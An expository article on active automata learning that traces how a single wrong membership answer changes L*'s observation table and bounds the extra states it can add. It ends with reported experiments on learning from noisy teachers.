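# How a single wrong answer derails L*-style exact automaton learners

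## How L* learns an automaton and what it assumes about the answers

In active automata learning, a program called the learner reconstructs an unknown finite automaton by asking questions about its behaviour. A teacher, which may be a person, running software or a physical device, answers them. Dana Angluin published the founding algorithm, L* (read "L star"), in 1987. Its descendants extract models from existing systems. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) lists smartcards and the network protocols TCP and SSH among the applications.

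L* is guaranteed to halt with the smallest correct automaton, after a number of questions that grows polynomially with the size of that automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. The proof assumes that every answer is correct. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, observed that for algorithms of this type there is often no guarantee that performance will "degrade gracefully" when that assumption fails. How much damage one wrong answer does depends on where the algorithm stores it and how it uses it afterward.

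### Words, automata and residual languages

A word is a finite sequence of letters from a fixed alphabet, including the empty word ε. A language is any set of words. A deterministic finite automaton has finitely many states, including one start state and some accepting states, and for every state and letter it has exactly one next state. It reads a word letter by letter and accepts if it stops in an accepting state. The regular languages are those that such automata recognise. For example, an automaton needs only two states to recognise the language of all words over the letters a and b with an even number of a's. One state means "even so far" and the other means "odd so far". The letter a switches between them, and the letter b changes nothing.

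Once an automaton has read a prefix u, all that matters is which continuations w make uw a word of the language L. The set of these continuations, {w : uw ∈ L}, is the residual language of u. In the even-a language, the prefixes ε, b and aa share one residual language, the words with an even number of a's. The prefixes a, ab and aaa share the other, the words with an odd number of a's.

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many residual languages, and its minimal automaton has one state for each. Two prefixes that lead to the same state must have the same residual, because the automaton accepts the same continuations from that state. Each residual therefore needs at least one state. One is enough, because the residuals can themselves serve as the states. The letter c then leads from the residual of u to the residual of uc, and a residual is accepting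 if it contains ε.

A learner has to find out how many residuals there are and which prefixes share one. It can never inspect a whole residual, which is usually an infinite set. For each prefix u, it learns only whether ue is in the language for a few suffixes e. L* uses these answers in place of the full residual, so a wrong answer misrepresents the residual.

### Two kinds of question

In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given word belongs to the target language, and the answer is yes or no (1 or 0). In an equivalence query, the learner proposes its current hypothesis, an automaton, and asks whether it is correct. The answer is "yes" or a counterexample, a word on which the hypothesis and the target language disagree. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) calls a source that answers both kinds of query a "minimally adequate teacher". The teacher may return any counterexample,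 so a successful method has to work with whichever one it receives.

To learn automata efficiently, a learner needs both membership and equivalence queries, as well as counterexamples. Angluin considers the languages that consist of a single binary word of length n, each of which can be recognised by an automaton with n + 2 states. If the teacher answers a failed equivalence query with only "no", each question of either kind may eliminate just one candidate word, so the learner can need 2ⁿ − 1 questions. For n = 20, that is over a million questions to learn a 22-state automaton. Angluin and Slonim, in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, cite proofs that equivalence queries without membership queries are not enough to learn finite automata in polynomial time.

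### The algorithm

L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Its rows are prefixes, its columns are suffixes, and the cell for prefix s and suffix e holds the answer for the word se. Some rows belong to chosen prefixes, which supply the states of the hypothesis. The other rows belong to the one-letter extensions of chosen prefixes and supply the transitions. At the start ε is the only chosen prefix and the only suffix. Reid and Cao (2023), in *Angluin's algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton*, give the procedure, which comes to six steps:

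1. Fill the table, with one membership query for each missing answer.
2. Repair closedness. The table is closed if every one-letter extension of a chosen prefix has the same row as some chosen prefix. If an extension sc has a row that no chosen prefix has, sc becomes a chosen prefix, and the learner fills in the rows of its extensions.
3. Repair consistency. The table is consistent if chosen prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same letter extends both. If s and t have equal rows but sc and tc differ in column e, the word ce becomes a new suffix. In its column s and t now differ.
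4. Build the hypothesis. Each distinct row among the chosen prefixes is a state, and the row of ε is the start state. A state is accepting if its row has a 1 in column ε. The letter c leads from the row of s to the row of sc.
5. Ask the equivalence query, and stop if the answer is "yes".
6. Otherwise make the counterexample and all its prefixes chosen prefixes, and return to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 make step 4 possible, because every transition has a target state in a closed table and only one in a consistent table. A suffix such as ce in step 3 is called a distinguishing suffix because its answers differ for two prefixes, which must therefore lead to different states. L* always separates two states on the basis of two different answers in one column, and it requires no further evidence. Later learners change parts of this procedure (discrimination trees and L# change the data structure, and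 Rivest–Schapire search changes step 6), but they separate states on the same kind of evidence.

### Two runs with correct answers

On the even-a language, L* first asks about ε, a and b, and the answers are 1, 0 and 1. The table is not closed, because a has the row 0 and the only chosen prefix, ε, has the row 1. So a becomes a chosen prefix, and L* asks about its extensions aa and ab.

| Prefix | Suffix ε |
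|---|---|
| ε (chosen) | 1 |
| a (chosen) | 0 |
| b | 1 |
| aa | 1 |
| ab | 0 |

Every extension now has the same row as some chosen prefix. The two chosen prefixes have different rows, so the table is trivially consistent. The hypothesis has two states, 1 (start, accepting) and 0. The letter a switches between them, and b leaves the state unchanged. This is the correct automaton, so the teacher answers "yes". The run took five membership queries and one equivalence query.

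That run needed only one suffix. Learning a language from the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* takes more. The language consists of the words over a and b in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and it has four residuals. L* asks about ε, a and b, gets 0 each time, and proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample bbb. L* then adds b, bb and bbb as chosen prefixes, with rows 0, 0 and 1. The rows of b and bb are equal, but appending b gives bb (row 0) and bbb (row 1), so the table is not consistent and L* adds b as a suffix. This separates bb from ε and b, which still have equal rows. Appending b to ε and b gives b and bb, whose rows now differ in column b, so L* adds bb as a suffix too.

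| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix b | Suffix bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (chosen) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b (chosen) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bb (chosen) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bbb (chosen) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bba | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bbba | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bbbb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four chosen prefixes have four different rows, and the second hypothesis is correct. The table has 27 cells but only 19 different words. The word bbb, for example, appears in the rows of b, bb and bbb, so a single answer can affect several rows.

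### Why the run ends

The proof that L* terminates shows that there are at most n distinct rows, where n is the number of states in the minimal automaton, and that every repair and every counterexample adds at least one new distinct row.

If every answer is correct, the table has at most n distinct rows, where n is the number of residuals of the language. This is because when two prefixes have different rows, some suffix completes one of them to a word in the language but not the other, so their residuals differ. A single wrong answer can give two prefixes different rows even though their residuals are the same, so the table can then have more than n distinct rows.

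A closedness repair adds a row that no chosen prefix had before, and a consistency repair separates two rows that were equal. Each repair therefore increases the number of distinct rows among the chosen prefixes. This number starts at one and cannot exceed n, so a run makes at most n − 1 repairs.

Each counterexample leads to at least one new distinct row in the table before the next hypothesis. Suppose the table is closed and consistent and has k distinct rows among its chosen prefixes. Reid and Cao show that the hypothesis then reproduces every cell of the table, and that any other automaton that does so with k or fewer states is the same automaton with its states renamed. This is because prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, so such an automaton needs k states, one for each row, and the rows of the extensions then fix all its transitions. Now let x be a counterexample.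 After step 6, the table has a cell for x (row x, column ε) that holds the opposite of the hypothesis's output on x. If the number of distinct rows stayed at k, the next hypothesis would have k states and reproduce all the old cells, so it would be the old hypothesis again. But it must also reproduce the new cell, which the old hypothesis does not. The number of distinct rows must therefore grow, so L* makes at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses.

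The argument also depends on correct answers about the counterexample x. The hypothesis and the target must actually disagree on x, and the membership answer in its cell must be right. If the cell wrongly holds the hypothesis's classification of x, the table remains consistent with the old hypothesis, and L* may propose it again.

The same counting limits the size of the table. When counterexamples have length at most m, Reid and Cao get a bound of n + m(n − 1) chosen prefixes and n suffixes. For the four-state language, whose counterexample has length 3, the bound is 156 cells, while the table in the run had 27. Wissmann (2026) checked a similar bound for L# in a proof assistant in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, and points out that the output needs no separate correctness proof because the game ends only when the teacher accepts the hypothesis. So wrong membership answers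 cannot make L* return a wrong automaton as long as the equivalence answers are correct, but they can invalidate the bound on the number of questions and therefore the guarantee that the run ends.

### Kinds of wrong answer

Membership answers and equivalence answers can both be wrong, but much of the theory allows errors only in membership answers. Angluin and Slonim concede that this may seem odd and defend it by describing a prediction task. The learner predicts how nature will classify each new example, with help from a teacher whose knowledge is incomplete. When a prediction is wrong, the counterexample comes from nature rather than the teacher, so it is reliable.

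The assumption is harder to defend when the target is software. Fica and Otop note that the equivalence of a program and an automaton is undecidable, so applications only approximate the equivalence query. Angluin's 1988 substitute is to draw random words from some distribution, compare their true classification with the hypothesis, and treat the query as answered "yes" if no disagreement appears. The chance of ending with an automaton that misclassifies more than a share τ of such words stays below δ if (1/τ)(ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2) words are drawn in place of the i-th equivalence query. With τ at 1% and δ at 5%, that means 369 words for the first query and about 69 more for each one after it. Sampling can miss every disagreement and so produce a false "yes", which ends the run with a wrong automaton. If the classifications come from an unreliable source, it can also produce a false counterexample,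 a word on which hypothesis and target agree. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) examines a set-up of this kind, in which random membership queries to a noisy device replace the equivalence query, so the same noise affects both kinds of answer.

Errors can also be transient, meaning the learner may get the right answer by repeating the question, or persistent, meaning the answer stays wrong however often the learner asks. Noise on a transmission line typically causes transient errors, while a teacher who is consistently mistaken about a word makes a persistent one. Angluin and colleagues regard persistent errors as harder to handle in general, because a learner that gets two different answers to the same question at least knows that one is wrong, even if it can't tell which. A learner that stores the first answer and never asks again makes every transient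 error persistent. Repeating questions can also expose unreliable human answers. Angluin and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to learn handwritten digits through membership queries failed because people classified blurs midway between a 5 and a 7 very inconsistently. An "I don't know" is a milder problem than either kind of error because the learner knows which answer is missing.

Longer words are more likely to be corrupted when noise affects individual letters. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) describes this kind of noise in real systems, where each input or output symbol can be noisy. If every letter has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a 6-letter word has about a 6% chance of containing at least one corrupted letter, and a 60-letter word has about a 45% chance. L* joins prefixes from counterexamples to increasingly long suffixes, so it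 makes some of its longest and least reliable queries late in the run, when much of the table is already filled in.

Finally, wrong answers differ in their effect on the table. A false difference gives different rows to two prefixes with the same residual, so the suffix that distinguishes them is spurious. A false equality gives the same row to two prefixes with different residuals. Both can arise in the last column of the four-state table. If the teacher wrongly answers 1 for bbabb, the row of bba becomes 0, 1, 1. No chosen prefix has that row, so L* makes bba a chosen prefix and adds a fifth state, although the language has only four residuals. If the teacher wrongly answers 0 for babb, the row of ba becomes 0, 0, 0, which is also the row of ε. The hypothesis keeps its four states, but the letter a now leads from the state of b back to the start.

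L* can at least partly recover from a false equality between two rows, because a later suffix may distinguish them. But it has no step that merges rows or removes a suffix or chosen prefix, so a false difference stays in the table for the rest of the run.

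## One wrong membership answer followed through the observation table

When every answer is correct, L* learns the even-a language with five membership queries, and its first hypothesis is the correct two-state automaton. One wrong answer among the first three is enough to produce a third state. Answering 0 for b, which belongs to the language, makes b look different from ε when it is equivalent, while answering 1 for a, which does not belong, makes a look equivalent to ε when it is different. In both runs traced here, all other membership answers and all replies to equivalence queries are correct, and the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample. L* asks about each word only once and copies the stored answer into every cell for that word, so it never gets a second answer that could reveal the error.

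Between two equivalence queries, L* decides what to do by comparing rows to check closedness and consistency. Van Heerdt, Sammartino and Silva (2017) explain in *Optimizing automata learning via monads* that closedness ensures that each transition leads to a state of the hypothesis, and consistency ensures that no transition is ambiguous. *On Learning Nominal Automata with Binders* (2019) formulates consistency as the requirement that whenever row(s) = row(s′) for two chosen prefixes, row(sa) = row(s′a) for every letter a. Neither condition refers to the target language, so the checks treat a wrong cell the same way as a correct one.

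### A false difference: the teacher answers 0 for b

L* queries ε, a and b and records the answers 1, 0 and 0. The answer for b should be 1. The table is not closed, because a and b have the row 0 and the only chosen prefix, ε, has the row 1. Suppose L* adds a to the chosen prefixes. It then queries aa and ab and receives the answers 1 and 0.

| Prefix | Suffix ε |
|---|---|
| ε (chosen) | 1 |
| a (chosen) | 0 |
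| b | 0 (wrong) |
| aa | 1 |
| ab | 0 |

The table differs from that of the correct run in only one cell. It is closed, since b has the same row as a, and it is trivially consistent. L* proposes an automaton with the correct number of states, two, and three of its four transitions are correct. The fourth, from the start state on the letter b, should return to the start state but leads to the rejecting state.

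That one transition makes the hypothesis wrong on exactly half of the words of every length from 1 upward. Both letters lead from the start state to the same state, so the hypothesis classifies aw and bw alike for every word w. Only one of the two has an even number of a's and belongs to the language, so the hypothesis misclassifies one word in each pair.

The teacher returns the counterexample b, which is in the language but rejected by the hypothesis. L* makes b a chosen prefix. It does not query b again because the table already has an entry for it, so that entry stays 0. It queries only the extensions ba and bb, and the teacher correctly answers 0 and 1.

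| Prefix | Suffix ε |
|---|---|
| ε (chosen) | 1 |
| a (chosen) | 0 |
| b (chosen) | 0 (wrong) |
| aa | 1 |
| ab | 0 |
| ba | 0 |
| bb | 1 |

The table is still closed, but it is no longer consistent. The chosen prefixes a and b have equal rows, but aa has the row 1 and ba has the row 0. These two rows differ at the suffix ε, so L* puts the letter a in front of ε and adds the result, a, as a new suffix. The new column has seven cells. The table already contains the answers for a, aa and ba, so L* queries only the other four words, aaa, aba, baa and bba.

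| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix a |
|---|---|---|
| ε (chosen) | 1 | 0 |
| a (chosen) | 0 | 1 |
| b (chosen) | 0 (wrong) | 0 |
| aa | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 1 |
| ba | 0 | 1 |
| bb | 1 | 0 |

The table is closed and consistent again. It has three different rows for a language with two residuals, and L* has queried 11 different words. The extra row, (0, 0), describes a prefix that is outside the language and still outside it after one more a. In the even-a language, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible in these two columns, because another a always changes the parity of the number of a's. L* cannot exclude (0, 0) without already having the rule it is trying to learn.

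The second hypothesis has these transitions, with each state named after its chosen prefix:

| State | Accepting | After letter a | After letter b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (start) | yes | a | b |
| a | no | ε | a |
| b | no | a | ε |

This hypothesis is better than the first, misclassifying 170 of the 1,024 words of length 10, about a sixth, where the first misclassified 512. From the state b, the letter a leads to the odd state and the letter b leads back to the start, so the automaton handles later letters correctly. It is wrong only on words that end in the state b, which are those with an even number of a's that finish with an odd number of consecutive b's, such as b, bbb and aab.

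Still, one wrong cell has produced infinitely many wrong classifications. L* never queried aab. It rejects this word because aa and ε have the same row, so it treats aab like b.

The details of the run depend on choices that L* leaves open. *Learning Automata* (2024), a one-page presentation of L*, only requires the learner to find two chosen prefixes, a letter and a suffix that violate consistency. The letter b would also have worked here, because ab and bb have different rows. L* would then have added the suffix b, the wrong answer would have filled a second cell (row ε, column b), and the run would have reached four states.

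### A false equality: the teacher answers 1 for a

This time the teacher answers correctly about b and wrongly about a. The first three answers are all 1.

| Prefix | Suffix ε |
|---|---|
| ε (chosen) | 1 |
| a | 1 (wrong) |
| b | 1 |

The table is closed and consistent after three queries. L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts every word, which is wrong on all words with an odd number of *a*'s. The teacher returns the counterexample *a*. L* adds *a* to the chosen prefixes, leaves its cell at 1, and queries *aa* and *ab*.

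| Prefix | Suffix ε |
|---|---|
| ε (chosen) | 1 |
| a (chosen) | 1 (wrong) |
| b | 1 |
| aa | 1 |
| ab | 0 |

Now both checks fail. The table is not closed, because ab has the row 0 and both chosen prefixes have the row 1. It is not consistent, because ε and a have equal rows but their extensions b and ab do not. L* repairs closedness first by making ab a chosen prefix and querying aba and abb.

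| Prefix | Suffix ε |
|---|---|
| ε (chosen) | 1 |
| a (chosen) | 1 (wrong) |
| ab (chosen) | 0 |
| b | 1 |
| aa | 1 |
| aba | 1 |
| abb | 0 |

The prefixes ε and a still have equal rows, but the rows for b and ab differ, so L* adds the suffix b and queries bb, aab, abab and abbb.

| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix b |
|---|---|---|
| ε (chosen) | 1 | 1 |
| a (chosen) | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| ab (chosen) | 0 | 0 |
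| b | 1 | 1 |
| aa | 1 | 1 |
| aba | 1 | 1 |
| abb | 0 | 0 |

The table is again closed and consistent, with three different rows, after membership queries on 11 different words. A learner that repaired consistency before closedness would have arrived at the same table. The row of a has a 1 in column ε, so its state is accepting and the second hypothesis still accepts a. It also accepts every other word that has an odd number of a's and ends in a, such as ba and aaa. At length 10, that is 256 of the 1,024 words.

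At first the wrong 1 hid the difference between the residuals of a and ε. The correct answer for ab revealed it, and L* separated the two prefixes. But the same wrong 1 now prevents L* from treating a and ab as equivalent, even though they have the same residual.

In a table with one column, a wrong answer about a prefix can both separate it from an equivalent prefix and group it with one that isn't equivalent, because there are only two possible rows. The wrong 0 for b gave it the same row as a, when it should have had the same row as ε.

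Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, follow a wrong answer for the string a in the same language through their own learner, which compares two prefixes on many suffixes. Its first hypothesis already has two states and the correct transitions. The only mistake is that both states accept, and the counterexample is again a. L* does worse on the same error because column ε in its first table both determines which states accept and provides the only evidence that two prefixes lead to different states. L* therefore misses a state and all the transitions that depend on it.

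### Which error triggers which repair

The position of the wrong cell matters less than the rows that it makes equal or unequal.

| Effect of the wrong cell | Response of L* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An extension has a row that no chosen prefix has | Closedness repair: the extension becomes a chosen prefix | ab, after the wrong 1 for a |
| Two chosen prefixes with different residuals have equal rows | Consistency repair, once their extensions differ in some column | a and b, after the wrong 0 for b |
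| Two chosen prefixes with the same residual have equal rows, but their extensions do not | Consistency repair, which adds a spurious suffix | ε and bb, after the wrong 0 for b and the counterexample bbb |
| An extension has the row of a chosen prefix with a different residual | No repair; a transition leads to the wrong state | b, in the first table with the wrong 0 for b |

When L* repairs closedness, it can promote a row that is entirely correct. The answer for ab was right when L* promoted ab, but the row of a, which should have matched the row of ab, was wrong.

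The suffixes added in the two traced runs also separate words that really do have different residuals. After the wrong 0 for b, L* added the suffix a because aa is in the language and ba is not, and both of those answers are correct. L* needed no added suffix in the correct run because column ε already separated words like b from a. The false difference, between b and ε, is in the old column ε. After the wrong 1 for a, the added suffix b correctly separates a from ε, and the false difference, between a and ab, is again in column ε.

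A consistency repair adds a spurious suffix when the wrong answer is in the row of a prefix's one-letter extension. This would have happened in the run with the wrong 0 for b if the teacher had returned bbb, another valid counterexample to the first hypothesis. L* would then have made b, bb and bbb chosen prefixes. The prefixes ε and bb have the same row, 1, and the same residual, so no suffix can truly separate them. Their extensions b and bbb also have the same residual, but the table contains 0 for b and 1 for bbb. L* could therefore add the suffix b to separate ε from bb.

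*Optimizing automata learning via monads* (van Heerdt, Sammartino and Silva, 2017) gives an example for comparing a spurious suffix with a genuine one in the same table. The target language contains every word over the single letter *a* except *a* itself. L* records 1 for ε and 0 for *a*, adds *a* to the chosen prefixes, and records 1 for *aa*. Its first hypothesis has two states and accepts the words of even length. The teacher returns the counterexample *aaa*, so L* adds *aa* and *aaa* to the chosen prefixes. Now ε and *aa* have equal rows, but *a* and *aaa* do not, so L* adds the suffix *a*.

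| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix a |
|---|---|---|
| ε (chosen) | 1 | 0 |
| a (chosen) | 0 | 1 |
| aa (chosen) | 1 | 1 |
| aaa (chosen) | 1 | 1 |
| aaaa | 1 | 1 |

Every answer is correct for this language, and so is the three-state hypothesis. Suppose instead that the target is the language of all words over a, which needs only one state, and that the teacher wrongly answers 0 for a. The counterexample aaa is valid for this target too, so L* makes the same queries, gets the same answers and fills in the same table. But ε and aa now have the same residual, and the suffix a separates them only because of the wrong answer, which occupies two cells of the table. The two cases first diverge at the next equivalence query, when the teacher answers "yes" for the language without the word a but returns a as a counterexample for the language of all words.

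### Why each repair leads to new questions

A closedness repair turns an extension sc into a chosen prefix. L* then adds a row for each word scd, where d is a letter, and queries scde for each suffix e unless it already has the answer. With two letters and m suffixes, that is at most 2m new queries, all on words that begin with sc. A consistency repair adds a column for a suffix ce, so every row gets one more cell, for a word that ends in ce.

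After the wrong 0 for b, L* asked six questions that the correct run did not need. Four of the words begin with b (ba, bb, baa and bba), and four fill cells in the new column (aaa, aba, baa and bba). L* did not use any of them to recheck b, because it assumes that the stored answer is correct. It looks instead at the continuations of a and b to explain why their answers differ.

If the teacher can err more than once, the extra questions also add risk. Suppose it answers each new word wrongly with an independent probability of 5%. The chance of at least one more wrong answer among six questions is then about 26%. Longer counterexamples increase the risk, because L* makes all their prefixes chosen prefixes and asks about all the extensions. The two runs on the even-a language used single-letter counterexamples, but Chen and colleagues point out that short counterexamples are rarely available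 in practice, and that the number of wrong answers met while refining the hypothesis can grow faster than linearly with counterexample length.

Their experiments also indicate how often L* fails as a result. The language model GPT-4o answered membership queries from a short description of each language, while the answers to equivalence queries were always correct. When the model gave direct true-or-false answers, its error rate was 15.6% and L* learned 7.1% of the target automata exactly. When the model instead wrote a program for each language to answer the queries, the error rate fell to 1.3%, but L* still failed on about a third of the targets. With correct answers, L* learned all the targets.

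These figures do not isolate the effect of one wrong answer. A faulty checking program may misclassify many related words while a sound one misclassifies none, so the 1.3% average probably includes some targets with many errors and others with none.

### Why the final table gives no sign of the error

Both repairs left the table closed and consistent, as intended. Angluin proved in 1987 that the hypothesis built from such a table reproduces every cell. The table contains the wrong 0 for b, so the second hypothesis has to reject b, and b can come back as a counterexample.

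A search for contradictions within the table would not have found the error either. Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, define a conflict as a contradiction between answers that no model of the target class can express. If the class consists of all finite automata, a table with one answer per word never contains a conflict. The words recorded as 1 form a finite set, and every finite set of words is a regular language, so at least one automaton agrees with all the recorded answers. Nothing in the table rules out a target language that contains bb and aa but not b.

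If the learner were told in advance that the automaton has at most two states, three different rows would prove that at least one answer is wrong. In the final table of the run with the wrong 0 for b, it could also identify the wrong answer, provided that there is only one. Of the 11 recorded answers, only the one for b would leave just two different rows if reversed. L* has no such limit, so it treats the third row as a third state of the target.

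The first counterexample contradicts the wrong cell. The hypothesis rejected b and the teacher said this was wrong, which implies that b belongs to the language, but the stored answer is 0. L* uses only the counterexample's word, as a source of new chosen prefixes, and never compares the implied classification with the cell. Angluin and colleagues built a learner that does use this classification to correct stored answers. In the even-a run, changing the cell to 1 would give b the same row as ε and bring the hypothesis back to two states, although the extra chosen prefix and the suffix a would stay in the table.

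## How many extra states one wrong answer can add

The wrong 0 for b led L* to build a three-state hypothesis for a two-state language, and later counterexamples can add more states. But if the target's minimal automaton has n states and the only persistent error is on one word w, no hypothesis of L* can have more than n + |w| + 1 states, where |w| is the length of w.

### Why the ceiling is n + |w| + 1

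Let L be the target language, and let L′ be the language that differs from L only on w. A teacher who is wrong only about w gives correct membership answers about L′. Angluin and colleagues describe errors the same way, with equivalence queries about the target and membership queries about a finite variant of it.

L* fills its whole table with answers about L′, so the argument that limits a correct table to n distinct rows still works, but the limit is now the number of residuals of L′. These residuals come from two groups of prefixes.

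If u is not a prefix of w, no continuation can turn u into w, so u has the same residual in L′ as in L. Such strings therefore have at most n different residuals.

If u is a prefix of w, exactly one continuation v completes it to w. The residual of u in L′ is its old residual with v added or removed. w has |w| + 1 prefixes, including ε and w itself, so at most |w| + 1 residuals change.

L′ has at most n + |w| + 1 residuals, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem it is regular and its minimal automaton has at most that many states.

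In *Incremental Construction and Maintenance of Minimal Finite-State Automata*, Carrasco and Forcada (2002) build such an automaton explicitly to add a word w to a dictionary stored as an automaton, or to delete one. They run the old automaton side by side with one that recognises only w. While the input matches the beginning of w, the combined automaton moves through modified copies of the old states, one for each prefix of w. At the first letter that departs from w, it enters the unmodified old states and stays there. Finally, they merge equivalent states and delete those that no word leads to any more.

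### When an error reaches the ceiling

Two conditions on the target are enough for L′ to need all n + |w| + 1 states:

- No two residuals of L differ by only finitely many words. Adding or removing one word then can't turn one residual into another, so every changed residual is new. Two changed residuals can't coincide either. If they came from different residuals of L, these would differ by at most two words, and if they came from the same one, the error changed it on two continuations of different lengths.
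- For every state of the original automaton, some word that is not a prefix of w leads there. Otherwise the changed residual replaces the old one, and the total doesn't grow.

The even-a language meets both conditions for every w, because every word belongs to exactly one of its two residuals and infinitely many words lead to each state. A persistent error on any w therefore gives L′ exactly |w| + 3 states. The language of words whose number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 also meets both conditions. In that language, the wrong answer 1 for bbabb at first added a fifth state, but L′ has ten states.

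Carrasco and Forcada's dictionary example adds fewer states than the maximum. The original automaton accepts bar and every repetition of ba (ba, baba and so on). It has seven states, including a rejecting state for words that cannot be extended to an accepted word. Adding the word bra could produce 7 + 3 + 1 = 11 states, but the result has eight. Only ε leads to the old start state and only b to the next one, and both are prefixes of bra, so modified copies replace those two states. The state after bra is equivalent to the existing state after bar, because both accept only the empty continuation, so only one of the four modified states, the one after br, is a net addition.

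A wrong answer can also remove states. The language of all words over the letter a except a itself needs three states. If the teacher wrongly answers 1 for a, every answer is 1, and one state is enough. The same bound limits this loss, because changing the answer for w a second time restores L. The target L can therefore have at most |w| + 1 more states than L′, which is two more in this example.

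### The even-a run continued to four states

With w = b, the upper bound for the even-a language is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 states, one more than the second hypothesis had. Suppose the teacher now returns, instead of a shortest counterexample, the string aab, which that hypothesis wrongly rejects.

L* adds aa and aab to the chosen prefixes and queries six new words. The teacher answers all six correctly. The table is closed but not consistent, because ε and aa have the same row, (1, 0), but their extensions b and aab have different rows, (0, 0) and (1, 0). Those rows differ in column ε, so L* adds the suffix b and makes six more queries.

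| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix a | Suffix b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (chosen) | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| a (chosen) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b (chosen) | 0 (wrong) | 0 | 1 |
| aa (chosen) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| aab (chosen) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ab | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bb | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| aaa | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| aaba | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| aabb | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table is now closed and consistent, with four different rows. L* has queried 23 different words, compared with five in the correct run. Column b separates ε and aa only because it repeats the wrong answer. The two words have the same residual in the target, so no suffix should separate them.

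The third hypothesis recognises exactly L′, so it misclassifies only the word b. It has twice as many states as necessary but is far more accurate than the previous two hypotheses.

Any counterexample other than w, not just aab, must increase the number of distinct rows. The stored answer for it is correct and contradicts the hypothesis, so the termination argument applies. Every hypothesis reproduces its table, so no hypothesis can equal L once the table contains the wrong cell. If the teacher returns w only when no other counterexample exists, L* therefore keeps adding states until it has all the states of L′.

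### Why errors on long words cost the most

To treat one word w as an exception, an automaton has to track, letter by letter, whether the input still matches w. Each additional letter in w therefore raises the maximum number of states by one. If the wrong answer concerns a 20-letter word, the two-state automaton for the even-a language can grow to 23 states.

The extra states add both rows and columns to the observation table. In the 23-state automaton, the only word that leads to each modified state is the corresponding prefix of w, so L* must make all 21 prefixes of w chosen prefixes. Each modified state also agrees with one of the two ordinary states on every continuation except the remaining part of w. Only that remainder can separate the two states, so all 21 suffixes of w must appear as columns.

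With two more chosen prefixes for the ordinary states, the table has at least 47 rows and 21 columns, or 987 cells, compared with five cells in the correct table. One of them holds the answer for a 41-letter word made of w, one more letter and w again, so an error on a long word leads to questions about words about twice as long.

When noise affects individual letters, longer words are more likely to get wrong answers, and each wrong answer can also add more states. Suppose each letter has a 1% chance of corruption and every corrupted word gets a wrong answer. Multiplying the chance of an error by the maximum number of extra states then gives about 0.4 for a 6-letter query and 28 for a 60-letter one.

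### Errors scattered over all words

The same proof covers any finite number of wrong words. Only prefixes of wrong words can have changed residuals, so each wrong word w adds at most |w| + 1 states. Angluin and colleagues measure error by table-size, the number of wrong words plus the sum of their lengths, which for a single word w is also |w| + 1. They credit Board and Pitt (1992) with an algorithm that builds the automaton for a language with finitely many exceptions. They use the polynomial bound on that automaton's size to show that automata remain learnable in polynomial time despite finitely many wrong membership answers.

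Errors scattered over all words differ in kind from a single wrong answer. Suppose a random process permanently flips the classification of each word independently with probability p. Lina Ye, Igor Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* that the resulting language is almost surely not recursively enumerable, meaning no computer program could list its words. It is therefore almost surely not regular either.

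For any language K and any ordering of all words, the chance that the noisy language agrees with K on the first m words is at most max(p, 1 − p)^m. For p = 0.001 and m = 10,000, that is about 0.005%. The bound tends to zero as m grows, so the noisy language equals K with probability zero. There are only countably many recursively enumerable languages, and a countable union of probability-zero events has probability zero, so the noisy language is recursively enumerable with probability zero.

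A non-regular language has infinitely many residuals, so the table has no final size. At any point in the run, L* has received finitely many answers and can still build a hypothesis, but there are always more states to find.

Noise that replaces letters does not always have this effect. For example, it leaves the language of all words of odd length unchanged, because replacing letters doesn't change a word's length.

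### How much random noise a learner can filter out

A learner that can never finish may still produce a useful automaton. Ye and colleagues tested this in experiments first published in 2022 and extended in a 2024 journal version. They generated random automata, added noise to each and let a learner query the noisy device. The learner was Kearns and Vazirani's variant of L*, which adds one state per counterexample and uses a tree instead of an observation table. The device always gave the same answer to a repeated query, so its errors were persistent.

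The experimenters replaced the equivalence query with a test on random words, averaging 99 letters, which the noisy device also classified. Even a perfect hypothesis fails such a test. By round 40 the test uses about 6,700 words, and with 0.1% of classifications flipped, the original automaton would disagree with the device on about seven of them. The experimenters therefore limited each run to 250 rounds.

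The distance between two languages here is the probability that a random word belongs to one but not the other. The "information gain" is the distance from the original automaton to the noisy device, divided by the distance from the original to the learned automaton. A gain above 1 means that learning removed some of the noise, and a gain below 1 means that the learned automaton is further from the original than the noisy device is.

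For flipped classifications they report these averages:

| Words flipped by the noise | Words misclassified by the learned automaton | Information gain | States in the learned automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.07 | 183 |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.11 | 142 |
| 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.75 | 95 |
| 0.15% | 0.027% | 5.5 | 77 |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 15.8 | 67 |

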